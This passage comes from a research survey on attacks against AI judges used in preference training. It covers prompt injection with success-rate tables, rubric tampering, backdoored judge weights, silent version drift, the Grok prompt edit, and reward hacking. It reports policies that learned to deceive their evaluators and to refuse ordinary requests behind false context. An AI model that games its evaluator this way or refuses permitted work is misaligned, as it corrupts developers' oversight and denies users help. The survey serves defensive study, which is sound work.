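For their April 2026 survey, Al Masoud and colleagues looked at 863 works and selected 45. They classify nine of these as attack studies and three as defense studies. The other 33 either evaluate AI judges or use them to evaluate something else.

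Eight of the nine attack studies attack a judge, and the other uses a judge to help attack another system. Six of the eight manipulate the text the judge reads, and two tamper with its training or rubric. The table of results includes only AI models as the judges under attack, so it does not compare them with people.

None of the three defense studies protects a judge from manipulated text. One detects whether an AI judge produced a set of scores, one looks for misused chatbots in OpenAI's store, and one finds and explains security flaws in software. Several attack studies do test defenses, usually with disappointing results. However, the survey probably excluded some relevant work in such a new field, because it admitted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations.

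The survey also shows that an attack's success rate in one test is a poor guide to its success in others. In the original study of an attack called JudgeDeceiver, average success rates were between 89 and 99 percent. When Maloyan and colleagues ran JudgeDeceiver against their two small judges, it succeeded only 23 to 24 percent of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a judge's measured robustness as an estimate that applies only to the attacks and test procedure used.

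### Judges from 2026

Most of these judges are small or out of date, but two studies from 2026 tested much stronger ones. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) of the AI safety research organization FAR.AI tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6.

Their judges had three tasks: marking answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and comparing an answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. An attack text replaced the whole answer and had to be the same for every question, so it contained no real solution. Other language models searched for attack texts 18 times for each combination of judge, task and prompt layout. The researchers then tested the best text from each search on new questions. On the 1 to 10 scale, a score of 5 or more counted as a success.

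| Judge and prompt layout | Correct or incorrect | Score from 1 to 10 | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary layout | 43% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, with a warning | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, answer as a tool result | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.6, ordinary layout | 66% | 80% | 2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with a warning | 36% | 89% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, answer as a tool result | 91% | 82% | 1% |
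| Qwen3-8B, ordinary layout | 91% | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, with a warning | 81% | 50% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer as a tool result | 100% | 96% | 53% |

Judges were much harder to manipulate when choosing between two answers than when doing the other two jobs. In the ordinary layout, which puts the rules in a separate system message, no judge chose the attacker's text more than 14 percent of the time. This supports the idea that a second answer helps by giving the judge something to compare a suspicious one with. The test slightly overstates the safety of pairwise judging, though, because the attack text had to beat a complete answer from a capable model. In preference training, the same policy usually writes both answers and they may be about equally good, so much weaker manipulation could decide between them.

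Gros and Gleave mainly tested whether presenting the untrusted answer as a tool result, such as a search result, would make attacks less successful. OpenAI's published rules give tool results no authority, so a model should be less likely to obey commands in them. However, this layout clearly made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly made them less successful in only one. The successful texts often claimed that another process had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suggest that models trust such claims more in a tool result because tools usually returned true information during training.

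A written warning that the answer might be manipulative was very effective for GPT-5.4 on the mathematics problems, but it helped most other judges less and had no consistent effect when judges scored answers from 1 to 10. Part of the weakness in scoring came from the program that read the verdicts, which took the first score in the judge's reply. An attack could therefore succeed if the judge repeated a high score before giving a low one. When the researchers changed the program to take the last score instead, which a developer could do in a few minutes, success rates often fell sharply.

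In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The models screened messages for safety, so the results apply only indirectly to preference labels. They compared these judges with Jev, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities for questions the developer has set in advance. They also measured how often each judge changed its verdict when given the same unaltered message twice, to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency for a successful attack.

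Direct commands and simple excuses got a judge to allow at most 6 percent of the harmful requests it had previously blocked, and telling a judge to ignore its question never worked. If this also holds for preference judges, the crudest form of prompt injection is becoming much less of a threat.

But adding a sentence that asked only why someone might make such a request, supposedly for a teaching slide, got 56 percent of the blocked requests past GPT-6 Astra, compared with 9 percent for Jev. Li, Huang and colleagues point out that letting such a message through isn't necessarily a mistake, since the added sentence changes what the user is asking for. Jev also flagged 27 percent of harmless requests, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the language models, so some of its apparent resistance may just be strictness.

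Jev did worse at recognizing fraudulent emails, a task with no simple rule to apply. It let through 19 to 29 percent of the emails it had previously flagged when they came with forged verdicts from other checking systems. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety-screening model, missed 62 percent of the fraudulent emails it had previously caught when they came with a false statement that they were training examples.

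The attacks that still work well against recent AI judges tend to supply false evidence or misleading context rather than instructions, and these can also fool people.

### The same altered answers for people and AI judges

Very few studies have given people and AI judges the same manipulated answers. The best known, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) by Chen, Chen and colleagues, added factual errors, fake references or richer formatting to answers and found that both people and AI judges were vulnerable, to varying degrees. Its AI judges are now several generations old, so its comparison between people and models is of historical interest.

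Later studies test some of the same things, but usually with people in a different role. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), a person inserted false statements into good answers, and three reviewers confirmed that the statements were false. The leading AI judges of the time noticed nearly all the errors that changed a whole paragraph but often missed subtler ones. The human reviewers did better, but they had an easier job. They checked a marked passage and answered yes or no, while a labeler may have to compare two long answers in a few minutes without knowing where to look.

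AI judges still have trouble with planted errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) made answers progressively less accurate and checked whether the judges' scores fell to match. A method that splits an answer into separate statements and checks each one tracked the number of errors more closely than the judges did. A developer could use such a method alongside a judge wherever a trusted reference answer exists.

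Human evaluators have a similar weakness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators gave credit for dense answers and many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The density also made them miss contradictions and factual errors. An attacker could therefore win more human preference labels with long, confident answers full of citations.

For *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to incorrect mathematics solutions, using seven techniques based on Aristotle's appeals to logic, emotion and authority. All 14 AI judges often gave the wrong solutions higher scores as a result, and instructions meant to protect the judges helped only somewhat. Speakers have used these techniques on human audiences for more than two thousand years, so the result is no reason to think people would have done better.

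*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked AI judges against human labels on 6,442 outputs from attacks on language models. The judges had to decide whether each attack had produced a harmful answer, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. They mostly erred by counting failed attacks as successful. Because the study treats the human labels as correct, it can't reveal cases in which people were fooled.

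Together, these studies suggest that planted errors and fake references can mislead both people and AI judges, and that people are also easily impressed by length and density. The clearest difference is in embedded commands, which have changed the verdicts of many AI judges but which a person would normally recognize as out of place in an answer. The studies don't show which kind of judge is easier to fool overall, because nobody has recently run the same test on current AI judges and working labelers.

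### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some authors have tried to manipulate AI judges outside the laboratory. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions for AI tools to give favorable reviews in 17 research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters, so a person reading the page wouldn't notice them, but they would be included in the text a model received from the file.

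Some conferences prohibit reviewers from using AI, and one author defended the hidden prompts as a way to counter lazy reviewers who used it anyway. The discovery showed that people will attempt such an attack when they have something to gain, but it didn't establish that any of the 17 papers got a better review. Job applicants have a similar incentive, and The Record's article on the NCSC's warning lists AI evaluation of résumés as another target, "at least in theory".

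The hidden text doesn't affect reviewers who read the paper themselves, but those who paste the file into a chatbot and copy its verdict are as vulnerable to it as labelers who secretly use AI.

### From a changed verdict to a changed model

All of these tests use a fixed judge and measure only its verdict. They show that an attacker can change a label, but the effect on a model trained with that label depends on several other things.

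In the tests, the attacker writes or alters one of the answers, but an attacker may not be able to do this in preference training. In the original form of RLAIF, the policy writes both answers and outsiders contribute at most the prompt. Text in the prompt appears before both answers, so a command to prefer the first or second answer would have no consistent effect on what the policy learns. The attacker would need to write a command that favors a certain kind of answer or get the policy to copy the attack text into one of its answers, for example while summarizing a web page.

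The attacker would also need to get the text into many comparisons. Suppose the text is added to one of the two answers at random and changes 30 percent of the verdicts that would have gone against that answer. Half of the altered answers would have won anyway, so the text changes only 15 percent of the labels in the comparisons where it appears. To change 5 percent of all labels, the share that Rando and Tramèr needed for a full backdoor, the attacker would have to alter a third of all comparisons. If the success rate were 5 percent instead of 30, altering every comparison would change only 2.5 percent of the labels.

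This calculation may understate the risk, because it counts only the changed labels. Every comparison that the altered answer wins, including those it would have won anyway, teaches the reward model to associate the attack text with a good answer. If the policy later produces similar text by chance, it will get a higher reward and learn to produce more of it. When a judge scores the policy's answers directly, the policy can discover such text without any attacker, as happened in Zhao's experiment with nearly empty answers.

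## Experiments on tampering with a judge's rules or weights

Someone who can edit the judge's rubric or tamper with its weights can change verdicts on answers they have never seen, while someone who plants text in an answer can change only the verdicts in which that answer appears. When a developer replaces labelers with an AI judge, far fewer people can affect the labels, but each person who controls the rules or the model can affect all of them.

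Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelers who do equal amounts of work, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt. Corrupt labelers will almost always supply about 1 percent of the labels. If one person writes the judge's rubric and has the same 1 percent chance of being corrupt, there is a 99 percent chance that no labels are affected and a 1 percent chance that all of them are. The average share of affected labels is the same, but the risks are different, because a scattered 1 percent may be enough for a backdoor but probably won't change a model's general behavior, while control of every label could.

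Even honest rule writers influence the labels. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), designers who choose the principles in a constitution build in at least some of their own preferences. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that if those principles are flawed, the AI judge will instill the flaws "consistently and efficiently". *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says that reinforcement learning in which a model grades every response against a rubric is increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

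### Rubric edits that pass validation

Developers often revise a judge's rubric, and they usually check the new version on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons with trusted labels. They then use the judge on other kinds of prompts, for which they may have no labels. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric could pass the benchmark check and still make the judge less accurate elsewhere, an effect they call rubric-induced preference drift.

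Their definition has two conditions. Let *A* be the share of comparisons on which the judge agrees with the trusted labels, either on the benchmark or in the target domain where the developer will use it. Changing rubric *R* to *R*′ causes drift if

$$A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau \quad\text{and}\quad A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \varepsilon$$

where τ is the smallest fall that counts as drift and ε is the fall that the developer will tolerate on the benchmark. With τ at 5 points and ε at 1 point, an edit that lowered benchmark accuracy from 73 to 72.5 percent and target accuracy from 62 to 55 percent would qualify.

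The attacker could edit the rubric but not the judge model, the prompts or the answers, and had small samples of labeled comparisons from both domains. An automated search looked for edits that would pass validation, with the open model Qwen3-14B as the judge. The comparisons came from five public collections: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena, RMB, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Ding and colleagues describe all five as human preferences, although an AI judge scored UltraFeedback.

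| Benchmark | Target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Real-world questions from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | Creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Anthropic's data (harmlessness) | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

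Target accuracy fell by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 points for harmlessness. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so on RMB the edited rubric removed most of the judge's advantage over guessing, while the judge's benchmark accuracy rose. At least 279 of every 1,000 labels in that domain must have changed.

Some drift can also happen by accident. When a similar search optimized only for the benchmark result, accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 69.8 to 65.1 percent, about two thirds of the fall caused by deliberate tampering, but accuracy on RMB rose to 85 percent. A modest fall in a new domain is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but the collapse on RMB under deliberate tampering would be hard to explain as an honest mistake of this kind.

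Reading the edited rubrics might not have revealed the tampering. In blind comparisons, two language models and human reviewers preferred them to the originals. The edits gave more weight to qualities that a reasonable person might want, such as brevity. In one example, a user asks whether the assistant cheats at games. Under the trusted label, the better answer said no and explained why cheating is unfair, but the judge using the edited rubric chose a bare denial. People looking for sabotage might have done better than the reviewers, who were choosing the better-designed rubric.

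Changing the judge model doesn't solve the problem if the developer keeps the edited rubric. With the same rubrics, accuracy on RMB fell by 21.7 points for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 18.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. In the other three domains, the two models lost between 2.1 and 7 points. DeepSeek-V3 had helped write the rubrics, so the Gemma results are better evidence that the drift carries over to an unrelated model.

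### From an edited rubric to a trained model

To test how the edit affected training, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 comparisons per domain with the original rubric and again with the edited one. They used DPO to train separate policies on the two sets of labels, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare the policies' answers. If the edit had made no difference, each policy would have won about half the time.

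When the training and test prompts both came from the target domain, the policy trained with the edited rubric won 40.2 percent of comparisons on real-world questions and 41.7 percent on harmlessness. It also did worse on the benchmark's own prompts. After training on harmlessness data from both domains, it won only 23.9 percent of comparisons on those prompts, even though the edited rubric had slightly improved the judge's benchmark accuracy.

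Editing a judge's rubric can bias the judge without lowering its accuracy, because accuracy measures how many labels are wrong but not whether the errors follow a pattern. In 1,000 benchmark comparisons, the judge made about 326 errors with the original harmlessness rubric and 309 with the edited one. If the 326 errors were scattered, they would partly cancel out in training, but if most of the 309 favored the answer that engaged less with the user, the policy would learn to disengage. In the researchers' case study, the policy did learn to refuse harmless requests.

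The policies were small, with 2 or 8 billion parameters. The harmlessness tests started from uncensored models, so a model with earlier safety training might change less. DeepSeek-V3 both edited the rubrics and compared the policies, but when separate reward models made the comparison, the policies trained with edited rubrics had similar win rates of around 40 percent in the target domains.

Ding and colleagues tried three defenses. They gave the judge correctly labeled examples, took a majority vote of three judge models, and required rubrics to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy Qwen3-14B still lost with each defense. For voting, it shows the panel's loss instead.

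| Target domain | No defense | Labeled examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Voting among three judges helped little because all three followed the same edited rubric. Checking rubrics against a second benchmark worked better in three domains but did not help on RMB, where the worst rubric passed both checks.

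A more direct check would be to run the old and new rubrics on the same target comparisons and have people read the cases where the verdict changed. People would have to judge these cases because honest revisions change verdicts too, but a few hundred is a manageable number. Ding and colleagues recommend auditing individual cases but didn't measure how well it works.

### Judges with backdoors in their weights

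People can read a rubric, but they can't check a model's weights by eye, because the weights are billions of numbers. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that developers make by training a general model on scored examples. The attacker poisons some of these examples so that the judge learns to give high scores to any answer containing a trigger. The attacker also trains their own model to put the trigger in every answer.

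The main judge was Mistral-7B, which rated answers from 1 to 5. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of its training examples. They also trained a version that compared pairs of answers. In the results below, the trigger was a rare word.

| What the attacker controls | Average rating | Top ratings after the attack | Wins in pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of some examples | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1% | 19% → 31% |
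| Text and labels of some examples | 1.4 → 3.0 | 25% | 28% → 25% |
| Text, labels and choice of examples | 1.5 → 4.9 | 94% | 23% → 95% |

An attacker with full control who poisoned 1 percent of the examples got the top rating 81 percent of the time. When the attacker controlled only the text, the two less conspicuous types of trigger didn't raise the ratings at all. The middle row represents a dishonest labeler who helps make the judge's training data. That labeler could raise ratings but had no success against the pairwise judge, the kind that produces ordinary preference labels.

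The successful pairwise attack was also easier to notice. On answers without the trigger, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 79 to 54 percent, so a routine accuracy test would have revealed a problem. The judge that gave ratings showed no such drop, although its agreement was only 43 percent to begin with.

Tong and colleagues tested three defenses against the strongest attack on ratings. Showing the judge five worked examples reduced the share of top ratings from 94 to 75 percent, and further training on clean data reduced it to 6 percent. Averaging the weights of two judges trained from the same base model reduced it to zero, even though the researchers had poisoned both. Averaging takes little compute and seems promising, but it would probably not remove a backdoor in the base model, because both judges would inherit it. The tests also used small, old models, and the attacker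 didn't try to get around the defense.

The newer *ToxScreen* (2026) covers larger models. It provides about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters so that researchers can test whether a defense recovers the hidden trigger. Some of these models misclassify unsafe material as safe. Some models also scored very differently on truthfulness tests, and poisoning made models easier to jailbreak. A backdoor may therefore leave signs that a tester can find without knowing the trigger.

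A backdoored judge, like Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model, can reward only what the policy writes. The attacker in *BadJudge* also controlled the model being judged, and so could guarantee that the trigger appeared in its output. An outsider who supplies only the judge can't guarantee this. The researchers didn't train a policy with their judges, so the effect on training is unknown.

### What a developer depends on when it rents a judge

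A developer that rents a judge sends comparisons to another company's servers and has to trust that company to keep the same model running under the same name. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* announced that requests for the March 25 version would now go to the May 6 version. Google presented this as a convenience, since customers would get the improved model without doing anything. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer described spending hours looking for a fault in their own code. The only sign of the switch was the version name in the data returned with each reply.

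*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 OpenAI let customers select dated model versions, while Anthropic and Google did not. The paper describes judges without dated versions as subject to "silent model drift".

Even an openly announced update can greatly change how a judge scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. The updates replaced between 37 and 59 percent of the proposals ranked in the top 30 percent. In the worst case, the updated Mistral-Small gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, so a person who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

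Such a judge would be nearly useless for reinforcement learning that rewards answers for beating their group's average. If each score independently had a 93 percent chance of being one particular value, all eight answers in a group would get that value 56 percent of the time (0.93⁸), and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. The failure depended on the task, since the same version could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews.

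*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 rented models from four providers to grade student essays. All five version changes made the scores clearly harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One provider also withdrew a model after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it graded the English ones.

A shift that changes every score equally doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher when a judge scores them at the same time, but it can mislead a developer who compares scores from before and after the shift. Suppose one answer scored 700 before an update that lowered all scores by 133 points, and another scored 600 afterward. The second answer looks worse, but the old version of the judge would have given it 733.

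Developers can detect many of these changes by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of items. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that if the items and their human labels never change, a change in the scores must come from the judge. Sunkavalli's study detected four of its five shifts with a set of 20 essays, and Zhang and Yang could diagnose the type of change with about 200 requests. These checks are good at finding broad changes, but a supplier who altered verdicts on one narrow topic could avoid detection if the fixed set didn't include that topic.

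The supplier of a judge model may also have reasons to interfere with it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to collect training material from Claude. Some requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made it a reward model for DeepSeek's training. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and is developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorized training without affecting legitimate customers.

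Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges but doesn't say how many involved grading. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the total as quite small, so the judging may not have had much effect on DeepSeek's models. The accusation still shows a supplier's power over a rented judge. The supplier can read the customer's requests, cut off access or deliberately make the output less useful. A developer that runs an open model on its own machines avoids these risks but still depends on whoever trained the weights.

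### An unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

The clearest public case of tampering with a model's rules involved a deployed assistant, not an AI judge. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated after South Africa genocide* reports that the change skipped the company's normal code review. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

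In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed an employee for an earlier change, in February, that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

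A New York Times reporter documented Grok's strange answers on the day of the change. A similar edit to a judge's rules might take much longer to discover, because the judge's verdicts go into a training file the public never sees. The edit to Grok was also crude, while the edited rubrics in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked like improvements.

Despite controls on the prompt, a July 7 update to other code changed Grok's behavior, and Grok posted Nazi references. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the team blamed outdated code, which it removed. Nobody at xAI described this as sabotage, but the incident shows that a company can guard its prompt and still leave other ways to change its model's behavior.

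### Whether a few files are easier to guard

A defender of AI judges could reply that it is much easier to protect a few rule files than to supervise thousands of workers. A developer can restrict who edits a file, require a second person to approve each change and restore an earlier version, but it has no similar control over the private intentions of 10,000 labelers. If xAI had enforced its own review process, the employee could not have changed Grok's prompt on their own.

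Requiring a second person's approval is less effective when a harmful edit looks reasonable. Suppose the editor and the reviewer each have an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupt. If an honest reviewer recognized every harmful edit, the chance of one getting through would be 0.01 percent, because both people would have to be corrupt. If an honest reviewer recognized only half of them, the chance would be about 0.5 percent, half of what it would be without a reviewer. The human reviewers' preference for the edited rubrics suggests that the recognition rate could be low.

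Rule files also change often. *PromptOps* (2026) treats revising a judge's prompt as continuing maintenance, because a judge left unchanged can come to agree less with people as its cases change. It warns that corrections can cause new errors on cases the judge used to handle well. A harmful edit could therefore pass as routine maintenance, and its author could plausibly call the damage a side effect.

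A judge's rules may also be spread across many files. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* gives an example of a rubric with criteria written for a particular question, such as whether the answer considers tuberculosis. If every prompt has its own rubric, each rubric affects few labels, but nobody is likely to read them all. An attacker would then have more reason to target the instructions or the model that produces the rubrics.

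The reply is more convincing about recovery. A developer that discovers a harmful edit and knows which labels it affected can correct the rubric and have the judge redo them. With corrupt labelers, the developer has to identify them and pay other people to redo their work. Access controls help less with the judge's weights. Restricting access to a downloaded model won't remove a backdoor it already had, and someone else controls the weights of a rented judge.

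## Training experiments in which the model learns to fool its evaluator

A policy can learn to exploit its evaluator even when all the labelers are honest and nobody has tampered with the judge, because training reinforces any bad answer that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly. Researchers have observed this with AI judges and with reward models trained on human preferences.

### How training finds a weakness

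*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias is the part of the judge's score that comes from features such as length, flattery or self-praise. During reward hacking, the average bias in the scores of the policy's answers grows. Suppose a policy can gain a point either by finding a better answer or by adding a sentence that declares its answer correct. Both points have the same effect on training, but adding the sentence is much easier.

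The policy still has to stumble on the weakness before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems, with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as nearly empty ones, that some judges accept as correct. For each kind, they calculated its exposure, the number of rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

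$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here *N* is the number of answers per step (256 in this experiment), *p* is how often the starting policy writes that kind of answer, and *f* is how often the judge accepts it. If *p* is 1 percent and *f* is 60 percent, the exposure is about 1.5, and the policy would collect 400 rewards in about 260 steps. If *p* were 0.1 percent instead, it would need about 2,600 steps. The real times are shorter because each reward makes the next one more likely.

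Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and they always started with the weakness that had the highest exposure. In just 6 of those 12 runs, that weakness was also the one the judge accepted most often. The policies collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a worthless kind of answer before it took hold. Lyu and colleagues counted a kind of answer as having taken hold when the share of test answers that were wrong, of that kind and accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points.

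All of this happened on hard problems. The algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when few of the others earn one. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If it accepts six, each of them scores only 0.5 above. Tricking the judge therefore raises an answer's score most on problems that the policy can't solve honestly, because few of the other answers are accepted.

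Lyu and colleagues had to plant the worthless answers through fine-tuning, because the original policy produced only 19 of them in 174,760 attempts. Without that fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which weakness a policy will exploit first, but not about how soon an ordinary policy would exploit one.

### Policies that fooled a stronger judge

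Liu and colleagues planted nothing, trained for longer and used open-ended requests, which have no reference solution. They used scores from a reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to stand in for what the developer really wants. It scored about 164,000 examples on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate it. Some of these judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, reasoned in writing first and learned from the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores.

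The small judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge, which was not used in this training, scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts so that the researchers could tell whether the policies had improved or had only learned to get high scores from the small judges.

The non-reasoning judges led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the full 9 points from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, nor did giving the largest judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each prompt.

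Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges got steadily higher scores from the reference judge, with slow gains until between steps 700 and 1,000 and much faster gains after that. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with false context that made it look correct. The Llama policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 answers they inspected.

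The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent in creative writing against Gemini 2.0 Flash, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and slightly below OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. The other two policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy. But another Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts.

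Those results weaken the case for pairwise judging as a defense. Gros and Gleave found that attack texts rarely beat a real answer in a direct comparison, but their attacks had to use the same text for every question. A trained policy can tailor its deception to each request, which probably explains much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and special formatting to the judge's prompt because policies had tried to trick the judge in preliminary experiments. After discovering the new deception, they rewrote the prompt several times, including with rules against this exact behavior, but the deception still fooled the reference judge. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind.

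When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning, the policies went back to ordinary reward hacking, so reasoning alone didn't produce the earlier results. One plausible explanation is that a small judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, making a small judge more faithful to the reference judge also helps policies trained against the small judge learn to fool the reference judge.

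### What agreement scores miss

Liu and colleagues also measured how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers. On their scale, 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Ordinary reward hacking |
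| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | High reference scores through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | High reference scores through deception |
| 4B, reasoning learned without it | 85.1 | Ordinary reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without it | 86.0 | Ordinary reward hacking |

The two 4B judges' scores differ by less than a point, but the judges had very different effects. The judge with the highest agreement still led to ordinary reward hacking. None of the six scores indicated that the policy would end up giving useless answers.

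A fixed test can't warn that a policy is learning to fool the judge, because the test answers come from models that haven't trained against that judge. Suppose the judge scores 95 percent of the test answers correctly, and the 5 percent it gets wrong are all the answers written in one unusual style. If the policy learns to write in that style every time, the judge will be wrong about every answer the policy produces, but its test accuracy will still be 95 percent.

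A judge that scores well on benchmarks can still be exploited in training. In *R-Align* (2026), two judges with similar scores on standard benchmarks each trained a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily for both copies, but one kept improving while the other got much worse at general tasks, science, coding and following instructions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate model it was built from, at 93.3 percent, was exploited in only one. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters encouraged longer and longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable. It concludes that such weaknesses affect the outcome more than benchmark scores do.

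*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes accuracy as a measure because it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, when some do no harm in training and a few even help. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted it only weakly.

Large differences in judge accuracy seem to matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later checked the same answers. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent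 in science.

The researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly credited a policy with satisfying and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

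Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. All of these results fit the conclusion of *RewardBench 2* (2025) that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

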